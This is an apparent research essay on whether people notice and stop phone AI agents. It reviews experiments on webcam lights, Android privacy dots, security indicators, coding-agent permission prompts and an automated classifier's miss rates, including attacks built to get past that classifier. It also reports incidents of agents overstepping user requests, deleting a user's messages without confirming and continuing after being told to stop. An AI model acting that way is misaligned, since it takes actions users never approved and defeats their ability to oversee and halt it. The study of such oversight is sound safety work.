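If an agent changes a delivery address without asking, the phone's owner has to notice the chip at the top of the screen to catch the change. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice chips like Gemini's, but several have tested similar indicators, mainly the light beside a laptop's webcam and the dot that Android shows when an app uses the camera or microphone. In most of these experiments, researchers turned on the indicator while people were busy and then checked who had seen it.

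### Lights and dots

Most laptop webcams have a small light beside the lens that comes on when the camera records. Manufacturers usually wire the two together so that the camera can't run without the light. But *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) points out that other researchers had found a way to record through some older Mac laptops with the light off.

Google added a camera and microphone indicator in Android 12, released in late 2021, and Android 17 also has one for location. According to the Android Open Source Project, even a momentary use of the camera or microphone keeps the indicator on screen for at least five seconds, and a momentary use of location keeps it there for at least ten. Tapping the indicator lists the app responsible, along with any that used the camera or microphone in the previous 15 seconds or location in the previous 20. A person who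 reacts much later won't find the app listed.

The location sign appears only for non-system apps running in what Android calls a foreground state, so something may be using the phone's location even when the sign is absent. None of the experiments below tested this sign.

### The light on a laptop

Portnoff and colleagues recruited 98 people through Craigslist and told them the study was about how people do various computer tasks. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing the puzzle game 2048 or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its blue light came on. Everyone then took a short paper test in front of the same laptop, and the camera came on again.

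The researchers measured noticing by asking people whether anything unexpected had happened, then offering them a list of possible events, and finally checking the recordings of the 94 who gave permission.

| Measure | Working on the computer | Working on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or camera without a hint | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light or the recording from a list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
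| Looked at the camera during the recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

The list may have jogged people's memories or tempted them to guess. The recordings suggest little guessing, because about as many people looked at the camera as picked it from the list, but the researchers had no recordings with the light off for comparison. Of the 46 people who looked at the camera while working on the computer, 33 did so immediately. The light may have caught their eye, or some of them may already have been looking that way.

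The paper test is more relevant to phone agents. Only 5 of 98 people noticed the light, even though they were sitting in front of the laptop. Someone who has asked Gemini to call a car and gone back to a conversation is in much the same position, and their phone may be in a pocket. The paper test always came second, so people might have stopped paying attention to the light by then. Portnoff and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but found no significant link between noticing the light the first time and noticing it the second.

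The type of computer task made no clear difference. When given the list, 54% of the readers and 36% of the essay writers reported the light or the recording, with the other two groups in between. But each group had only 20 to 28 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### Seeing a sign without understanding it

Of the 44 people who noticed something during the computer task, 20 reported only the light, not the recording. Some may not have realised they could choose more than one answer, but others probably didn't know what the light meant.

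Even people who understand a light may find an innocent explanation for it. Portnoff and colleagues also surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and 19 said that the light had once come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them thought that this was normal or that someone had made a mistake, and they may well have been right. The other had ransomware that turned on the webcam to frighten its victims. The owner of a phone agent has an even better innocent explanation for the chip, because they asked the agent to do something.

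Phone dots can be hard to interpret too. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports interviews with adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities about security and privacy notifications. One participant associated the microphone dot with the status light in workplace software such as Microsoft Teams, and another guessed that it meant wifi. The first participant hadn't reported seeing the screen-recording indicator but correctly said what it meant when asked. A few interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, but they suggest that people can notice an indicator without understanding it, or miss one they would understand.

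### The dot on a phone

Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, recruited 122 Android users to test the dot. Participants used their own phones to open simulations of four popular apps in a web browser. Two tasks, taking a photo in WhatsApp and making a voice call in Facebook Messenger, gave the app an obvious reason to use the camera or microphone. In the other two, access was hidden. The simulated camera came on while participants posted a tweet, and the simulated microphone came on while they looked for a song on Spotify.

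Each person saw the dot in one obvious and one hidden task. After every task, they said whether the app had used the camera or microphone and, if so, when. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if both parts were right. They left out two people who reported hidden access when there was no dot to reveal it.

| Access | With the dot | Without the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, hidden | 4 of 63 (6%) | 0 of 57 |
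| Microphone, hidden | 2 of 57 (4%) | 0 of 63 |
| Camera, obvious | 53 of 57 (93%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Microphone, obvious | 47 of 63 (75%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |

When access was hidden, 5% of people identified it if the indicator dot was shown, and nobody did if it wasn't. When access was obvious, 83.3% identified it with the dot shown and 77.5% without it.

The result for hidden access is discouraging because the study conditions made participants more likely to notice the dot. The researchers had introduced everyone to it beforehand, along with other new Android features. After the first task, participants also knew they would have to say whether the app had used the camera or microphone, which gave them a reason to look that ordinary phone users don't have.

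Only six of 120 answers were correct, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. One or two of those six may have been guesses, since two people reported hidden access when no dot was there. The 0% rate among people shown no dot is weak evidence, because they had nothing to notice and the researchers excluded anyone who claimed to have noticed something.

When access was obvious, the dot made no statistically significant difference, but if the answers are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of 16. Most of the apparent gain came from the microphone, which gives fewer other clues than a camera preview does. The dot may therefore help people confirm access they already half suspect, even if it rarely alerts them to access they don't expect.

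#### Regular users

Most participants had older phones without the dot, so they might have needed more time to get used to it. Guerra and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 33 who regularly used Android 12 or later, and only 4 of them noticed the hidden access.

That leaves only 2 of the other 87 participants who noticed. Regular users did better than newcomers, but they should have done worse if habituation were the main problem. The difference is barely significant by a standard test, and it depends on six people, who may have differed in other ways. Still, it's a reason not to assume that people become less likely to see an indicator with each extra day of use.

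#### The screenshots

After each task with the dot, participants looked at screenshots of what they had just done, including one that showed the dot, and could change their answers. Of the 114 people who had missed the hidden access, only 10 found it this time.

Inattentional blindness can't easily explain this, because the participants had finished the task and had nothing else to attend to. Some may not have bothered, since they could keep their first answer by moving on. Others may have seen the dot but failed to connect it with the camera. The dot may also be too small.

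### Two seconds to the first look

*Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 29 university students looked instead of relying on what they remembered. The students alternated between quizzes and a game that kept their attention on a different part of the screen. An indicator appeared near the start of each task and stayed for eight seconds. The researchers compared Android's standard indicator, shown as a small camera or microphone icon, with two designs of their own, a disk that pulsed and changed colour and a coloured bar that slid along the top edge of the screen.

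| Indicator | Average time looking at it, quiz | Average time looking at it, game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 966 ms | 0 ms |
| Pulsing disk | 2,114 ms | 225 ms |
| Sliding bar | 11 ms | 0 ms |

During the quiz, participants first looked at the standard indicator an average of 2.2 seconds after it appeared, and at the disk after 1.8 seconds. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The equipment was much cruder than the laboratory eye tracker in the five-day scanner study. The software estimated each student's gaze from the phone's camera and required only 70% accuracy before a task could begin. It counted any look within 250 pixels of the indicator, an area that may include some of the quiz on a phone. A student reading near the top of the screen could therefore have added to the 966 milliseconds without seeing the icon. Stray looks probably don't explain the whole figure, though,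 because the software recorded almost no looks at the sliding bar, which was also at the top.

The researchers excluded 40 of the 174 observations, three because the looks were too brief to trust and 37 because the student finished the task too quickly, often before the indicator appeared. Excluding students who had no chance to see the indicator makes sense, but some of the other excluded students may have been the most absorbed in the task.

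The order of the tasks may also explain part of the drop from 966 milliseconds to zero. For every student, the standard indicator appeared in the first quiz and didn't appear in a game until the fourth task, when the indicators were no longer new. The sliding bar appeared in a game first and then in a quiz, and hardly anyone looked at it either time.

Even so, the zero result is hard to dismiss. A game that holds a person's attention in one place can apparently keep them from looking at the indicator. But that comparison included at most 29 students, so as many as one in ten people might look in the same situation.

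The average of 966 milliseconds doesn't show how many students looked during the quiz. Half of them might have looked for about two seconds each, or nearly all of them for about one. Students may also have looked without noticing, and nobody asked them what they had seen. The 2.2-second figure leaves out everyone who never looked, so it doesn't show how long a typical owner takes to notice an agent.

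People were similarly quick in the laptop recordings, where everyone who looked at the webcam during the computer task did so within four seconds. People who notice a sign seem to do so soon after it appears, perhaps because the change draws the eye. Neither experiment could detect people who would have noticed after half a minute, since the signs had disappeared by then. But if the first few seconds matter most, owners are most likely to notice Gemini's chip at the start of a task, when they expect it and nothing has gone wrong yet. The chip may look the same when the agent later enters a stranger's address.

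### Bigger signs

Portnoff's and Guerra's teams also tried indicators that were much harder to miss. For webcams, Portnoff's team used a see-through red camera symbol that filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the upper right corner and kept blinking, for ten seconds in all. They tested it on 81 people, who watched a video and then took the paper test. Of these, 37 had only the ordinary light and 44 also had the symbol.

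For phones, Guerra and colleagues designed a pop-up with a red icon and a line of text naming the app using the camera or microphone. While it was showing, red bands along the sides of the screen widened and narrowed. The pop-up didn't block the app, and it disappeared after five seconds. In the follow-up, 38 people did the same four tasks as before, some with the ordinary dot and some with the pop-up.

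| Setting | Noticed the ordinary sign | Noticed the bigger sign |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, watching a video | 15 of 37 (41%) | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Laptop, working on paper | 2 of 37 (5%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Phone, hidden camera | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Phone, hidden microphone | 4 of 19 (21%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

These gains are far larger than any from redesigned browser warnings. The groups are small, and the microphone result on its own is only just significant, but the other three differences are too large to be explained by chance.

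The red symbol clearly helped people notice the indicator more than it helped them understand what it meant. Only 25% of the people who had the symbol reported that the webcam had begun recording during the video, compared with 38% of those who had only the light, though that difference could be chance. Some people remembered only red arrows or shapes. Participants understood the phone pop-up better because its text stated what they had to report, which was that the app had used the camera or microphone.

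We can't tell which feature made the difference, because each team changed several at once. Portnoff and colleagues found that an ordinary webcam light blinking once every two seconds worked no better than a steady one, though a faster blink might work better. People didn't see the sliding bar in the eye-tracking study, so motion alone doesn't seem to be enough.

The participants in the phone follow-up also had good reason to watch for camera and microphone use, because the researchers had shown them both signs beforehand and some had taken part in the first experiment. Someone who had never seen the pop-up might notice it just as easily, because it is large, but mistake it for an advertisement.

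No independent team seems to have repeated either phone experiment by late 2026. The nearest newer evidence concerns headsets that can record the people around their wearer. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) reports that people gave purely visual indicators poor ratings for usefulness. They rated all indicators as less useful when the bystander's attention was limited and the situation was private. These ratings don't measure whether people noticed the indicators, but they fit the laptop results, in which people working on paper usually missed the light. An agent could add a sound or a vibration to reach an owner who isn't looking at the phone, but none of these experiments tested that.

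### Signs that go missing

Some indicators work only if people notice when one is missing. For years, banks told customers to look for a padlock in the browser before typing a password. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this on 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, by removing the padlock and the "https" in the address. All 63 people whose answers could be verified typed in their passwords anyway.

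The researchers next removed a picture that each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real website. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, but 58 of 60 people logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. A notice in place of the picture, which misspelled "maintenance", claimed that the bank was upgrading the feature, so this wasn't purely a test of how people respond to a missing indicator. An attacker can offer a similar excuse, and so can an agent misled by planted text.

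Only the final clue, the full-page warning, stopped many people. Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing the three clues directly, because everyone saw them in the same order and may have grown suspicious by the end. Three people refused to take part because of security concerns, so the sample may also lack the most careful customers.

Twelve years later, Google ran a much larger test. Some companies pay for a certificate that ties their website to a legally registered business, and Chrome used to show the company's name beside the web address. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of users in each group. On sites with these certificates, people submitted forms at almost the same rate whether the name was shown (43.45%)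 or hidden (43.49%). The researchers also found no significant change in how often people let Chrome fill in a credit card number, downloaded files or left the page.

People did open the panel behind the name more often when the name was visible (0.25% of page loads) than when it wasn't (0.02%). But they rarely did anything in the panel, so many of these clicks may have been accidents or idle curiosity. So a visible, clickable sign can attract attention without affecting any important decision.

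The websites in this experiment were genuine, so people were right to carry on as usual. Many people had probably reached them through a bookmark or a familiar address and didn't need the company name. The experiment shows that the name's absence alone didn't worry people, but they might have noticed its absence on a site that looked suspicious in other ways. Among 20 popular sites the researchers checked individually, one had noticeably fewer visits per user without the name, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in how much they browsed.

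An online survey tested whether people notice an indicator that is present but wrong. In it, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC. For some, the country code beside the company's name was wrong, such as the one for Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% of any group remarked on it, and people who saw a wrong code felt no less comfortable about logging in. The code was a tiny detail in a familiar place, much like one altered line in an agent's order summary.

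#### When people are looking for the sign

Some people notice when a security indicator is missing. In an experiment reported in *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) showed 1,880 people an unfamiliar online plant shop and asked whether it was safe to order. When the padlock icon was there, 44% mentioned it. When the researchers removed it or replaced it with a different icon, about a quarter mentioned that it was missing. Only about a fifth of those who did would still have ordered.

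This result and the bank experiment's can both be true. People who are already wondering whether a shop is safe look for evidence, and they count a missing padlock against it. Bank customers who just want to check their balance have no reason to look for a padlock, and an agent's owner is usually more like them.

People also trusted the padlock more than they should have. It shows only that the connection is encrypted, but 51% thought it meant the site was safe for entering data. An owner might similarly take Gemini's chip as a sign that the phone is supervising the agent, when it shows only that the agent is running.

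The most important sign a phone agent can fail to show is an approval prompt. If Gemini changes a delivery address without showing one, an owner who relies on the prompt has to notice that it's missing, probably while reading something else. The bank customers had a better chance of noticing a missing sign because they were looking at the page where it should have been.

### Bigger signs over weeks

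People notice bigger indicators much more often at first, but none of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Phones use their cameras and microphones for ordinary reasons all day, so a red pop-up for every photo and voice message would soon become familiar. It would also annoy people, and some would turn it off if they could.

The pop-up might keep some of its advantage over the dot, because people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli. Across both hidden tasks in the phone follow-up, people noticed the pop-up 71% of the time and the dot 11% of the time. In the three-week app-install experiment, each fixed warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. As a rough estimate, if each showing lowered the odds of noticing the pop-up by the same 2.7%, people would notice it only 11% of the time after about 112 showings.

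That would take 11 days for someone whose phone showed the pop-up ten times a day, and nearly four months for someone who saw it once a day. The calculation leaves out any overnight recovery and assumes that people stop noticing pop-ups at the same rate as they stop refusing apps, which nobody has measured. It mainly shows that the time depends on how often the pop-up appears.

A phone could therefore keep the dot for routine use and reserve the pop-up for access that doesn't fit the task, such as a music app turning on the microphone. Guerra and colleagues' hidden tasks involved this kind of access. But if a phone could reliably detect such access, blocking it and asking the user might work better. An agent's maker could define some of these cases in advance, such as any change to an address or a payee.

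A field experiment could test whether people keep noticing a pop-up more often than a dot. Researchers could give half the participants the dot and half the pop-up for a month. In the first week and again in the last, they could make the sign appear once when there was no good reason for the camera to be on. The camera could stay off, so they wouldn't need to record anyone. If participants still noticed the pop-up far more often in the last week, it might be worth the annoyance.

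## How people approve and interrupt AI agents in use

Studies of browser warnings, cookie banners and camera lights give only indirect evidence of how people supervise AI agents. Programmers already supervise agents every working day, and Anthropic has published figures on how often they approve or refuse an agent's actions and how often they interrupt it. Researchers have also begun to run experiments in which people oversee agents that make mistakes.

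### How a coding agent asks permission

If a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a website's checkout page, it reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer to test the result. By default, it asks for approval before editing a file or running a command (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The user can approve, refuse, or tell it not to ask again about commands of that kind. Claude can also present a plan and wait for the user to accept it.

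Users who find the prompts tiresome can turn them all off. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes effort to set up and hinders tasks that need the internet.

The most detailed records of people supervising an AI agent come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, explains that because Claude Code is its own product, the company can follow a user from one session to the next and see what leads to an interruption. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's public interface for developers, Anthropic sees only isolated actions. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through that interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere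 else*. But Claude Code is a single product made for people who can read a command, and many phone owners can't.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

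Both figures also exclude prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages to run, which has much the same effect. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

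Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. They must be reading at least some of the plans, because people who approved everything by reflex would approve plans too. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to change it, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a danger. A programmer might just want a smaller change or an extra test.

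A study of a different agent provides some evidence for this second explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser. Participants often added their own preferences at the planning stage, and several changed their goal once they saw a result. Much of the 39% is probably editing of this kind. To find out how much of the 39% is vigilance, researchers could put one harmful step into a plan and count how many people object to it.

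People may catch mistakes in a plan even if they read it only to improve it. A plan describes the whole task before the agent starts, when changes are easy to make. A prompt about a single command interrupts the work and usually leaves nothing to improve. For Gemini, the plan would be a good place to show a delivery address.

### The planted command

Anthropic's experiment directly measured how often people caught a planted dangerous command. A research vendor recruited paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command appeared only as text in the prompt, so approving it did no damage.

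Of the 1,053 testers, 13.6% refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic then tested its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands. The table shows how often the testers and auto mode agreed. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where they disagreed, and the other two cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
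|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection beyond auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The testers and auto mode seem to have missed many of the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous.

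#### Early and late in a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. If the two groups of testers were 50 prompts apart, the odds of refusal fell by about 2.7% per prompt, the same as for fixed warnings in the three-week app-install experiment. The close match is partly luck, because the 50-prompt gap is an assumption and Anthropic doesn't report the actual one.

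The decline fits both habituation and the low-prevalence effect, but it could also occur even if nobody's attention faded. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them all. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose at random when each tester would see the command. If they didn't, the late group may have contained more fast clickers. Careful testers may also have finished or given up sooner. A better test would assign the planted command at random to, say, the fifth or the sixtieth prompt, and keep track of everyone who left before reaching it.

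#### How far to trust the 13.6%

The practice environment probably made the testers careless, but other features of the experiment would have made them more likely to refuse. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real use may look routine.

The study supported a product change and has not been peer reviewed. Anthropic gives no examples of the planted commands and doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the few refusals may not reflect any skill at spotting danger.

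But even if people protecting their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

### Automated review as a substitute

Auto mode uses a second AI model, the classifier, to review any action that could do real damage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false explanation can't influence the decision. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders it. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user.

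A check's false alarms matter as well as its misses, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In the tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

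Those 52 cases are the most relevant to phones because they involve an agent that oversteps while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a phone owner who says "sort out my grocery delivery" has not agreed to let the agent change the delivery address.

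Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an independent stress test in which automated permission systems missed some overstepping actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

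Auto mode did better against prompt injection. Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against its latest models with no check, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection.

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of review in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than that from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. It also relies on another AI model's judgment of harm. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions,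 auto mode's share of harmful sessions would look too small if the mode led to more flags for harmless reasons.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode began replacing manual approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. Automated review is therefore spreading beyond programmers, but Anthropic notes that its safety figures apply only to Claude Code. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

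### Experience and interruptions

Users who don't approve each step can still stop the agent while it works. Anthropic found in its February study that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The Decoder reports that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between consecutive user messages, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

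Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users review every step, so they can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach could well be a better use of their attention, since most steps are harmless.

It's possible to work out what this explanation requires. Suppose interruption rates depend only on whether a session runs without approvals, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Let *a* be the rate in sessions without approvals and *m* the rate in the rest. Then

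0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

and the solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. So the change of strategy can explain the whole increase only if people interrupt about 21 times as often when they aren't approving steps. If the true difference is smaller, something else must contribute. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, for example, on which it makes more mistakes.

The same figures can also mean less oversight. In more than 40% of their sessions, experienced users had given up the chance to refuse an action before it ran, and they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. When people did interrupt, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A correction may sometimes prevent harm, but none of the five reasons The Decoder lists is specifically about preventing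 harm.

The people with 750 sessions aren't typical either. The sample includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also cautions that users must approve each action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

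Interviews with software practitioners, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), give both readings some support. How closely people watched an agent depended on the task's risk and complexity, as we would expect if they were directing their attention well. But it also depended on trust and time pressure, and they tended to supervise the agent less as their confidence grew.

Averages may hide large differences between people. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes four types of user, from those who leave the agent alone to those who take over the task. Some people stopped an agent before it had made any mistake, particularly when they were repeating a task because of earlier errors. A count of interruptions would include these cautious stops as well as those that caught a mistake. To tell whether frequent interruptions reflect caution or caught mistakes, we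 would need to know how many harmful actions each group of users let through.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

Four recent sets of experiments come closer to that number, because the researchers knew which of the agent's actions or answers were wrong. Yan had people supervise a simulated personal assistant. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, showed people recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on websites designed to mislead. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In one of their later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge answers that Magentic-UI had found online.

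| Study | What people reviewed | People | Share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | A prompt before every action | 34 | 60% of actions outside the task |
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of an agent on deceptive websites | 22 | 25% to 82% for the five hardest designs |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed a basic test | 36 | 39% of hidden faults |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers | 12 | 39% to 65% of wrong answers, depending on the display |

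All of these rates are higher than the testers' 13.6%, but problems were also far more common. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Two-thirds of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's study were wrong, and two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code. Participants had little to do except supervise, whereas a phone owner may be busy with something else.

#### Everyday errands

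The tasks in Yan's study are the closest to a phone agent's work. The participants had no professional software background, and the simulated day included email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, and they spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

Some of their approvals were arguably not mistakes. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the group agreed, although nobody had asked for the call. Without that action, the share they blocked rises to 68%. But 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. No real money or data was at risk, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

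Another group of 44 saw prompts only for the ten actions that an AI model had picked out for human review. These included all seven that went beyond the task, so 70% of this group's prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% in the first group. If people missed bad requests mainly because they were rare, this group should have done better, but it blocked 53.9%. The small difference between the groups could be chance, and bad requests were far more common in both than one in a thousand. Still, the result suggests that filtering out safe requests isn't always enough. The filter in Yan's study left the decision to the user, whereas auto mode blocks a suspicious action itself.

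A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, they set 114 to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Including actions stopped by a "never" rule, this group blocked only 40% of actions outside the task, about 20 percentage points less than people who had set no rules. Yan can't explain the difference, but the result is a warning about Gemini's "Ask every time" setting, which feels cautious but protects people only if they later refuse. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

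#### Deceptive websites

When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of 16 deceptive designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People watching the recordings avoided at least 91% of the designs Operator had avoided. The other five are a better test of human judgment because Operator had not already made a safe choice.

| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
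|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People supervising the agent did better on four of the five, mainly because they tended to stop the task at the first thing they didn't expect, such as the agent not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This works even if a person never identifies the trick, but it requires watching the agent and would also end some harmless tasks. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

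Supervising Operator also narrowed what participants saw. Several looked only at the product or browser tab it had chosen and missed the alternatives. One later found that the rubbish bags Operator had picked were smaller than expected. The participants could at least watch the screen, while a phone owner using Gemini has to tap the chip first.

#### Checks that miss the fault

In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues saw where people's checks failed. The 36 programmers produced 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden fault. In 65 of these, they did more than run the required test. But only 40 attempts included a check relevant to the task, and only 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. Programmers recognised the fault in 30 attempts and fixed it in 26 of those. Two more faults went away through other checks.

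For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Rerunning the example is like checking the total on a grocery order but not the address.

People rarely knew they had missed something. For 34 of the 43 faults that remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A better display may increase false confidence. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a redesigned interface helped 12 people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, from 73% to 77% of all answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old design and 4.8 with the new one.

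An agent's account of its work can also mislead people. In the first of these studies, one person asked Magentic-UI to order a pizza and some side dishes. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but there were only two. To avoid this on a phone, the final prompt could show details from the grocery app instead of the agent's summary.

#### Practice and feedback

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden faults people fixed. Skill in the programming language did, with beginners fixing 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. The first result is a reason to doubt that regularly using an agent makes someone better at supervising it. Phone owners may still supervise an agent better on tasks they know well, such as their weekly shopping.

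Feedback may help programmers fix hidden faults. They fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though they may also have improved through practice. The effect of a single obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. When a hidden fault came straight after a failed test, programmers fixed 12 of 24, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

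None of these experiments used a phone, and no published study seems to report how often people catch or stop a phone agent's mistakes. *DroidRetriever* (2025) describes an agent that looks up information in phone apps. It suggests that an agent needing help should get its owner's attention with a vibration in a quiet place and speech in a car, but it doesn't estimate how often owners would respond.

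### When the user says stop

A person who notices an agent's mistake may still fail to prevent it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Another 42 involved a failed intervention or handover, and in 25 of those the agent carried on, or went further, after the user objected. Collections of incidents over-represent dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail in ordinary use.

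Yan describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only more text for the agent to process. A stop button is safer if the phone's operating system enforces it by cutting off the agent's access to apps, because it then works even if the agent ignores the instruction to stop.

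## An estimate for phones: who will notice, and who will press stop

Even a stop button that always works helps only if the phone's owner presses it in time. The experiments on indicators, warnings and coding agents provide enough numbers to estimate roughly how often owners would do so. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the estimate is most useful for showing which guesses matter.

### Five probabilities

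Each of the five steps from an agent's mistake to a stopped task has a probability that applies only to people who have completed the earlier ones. When no prompt holds the action back, the chance of a stop is the product:

P(stop) = P(looking) × P(notices | looking) × P(understands | notices) × P(judges it wrong | understands) × P(stops in time | judges it wrong)

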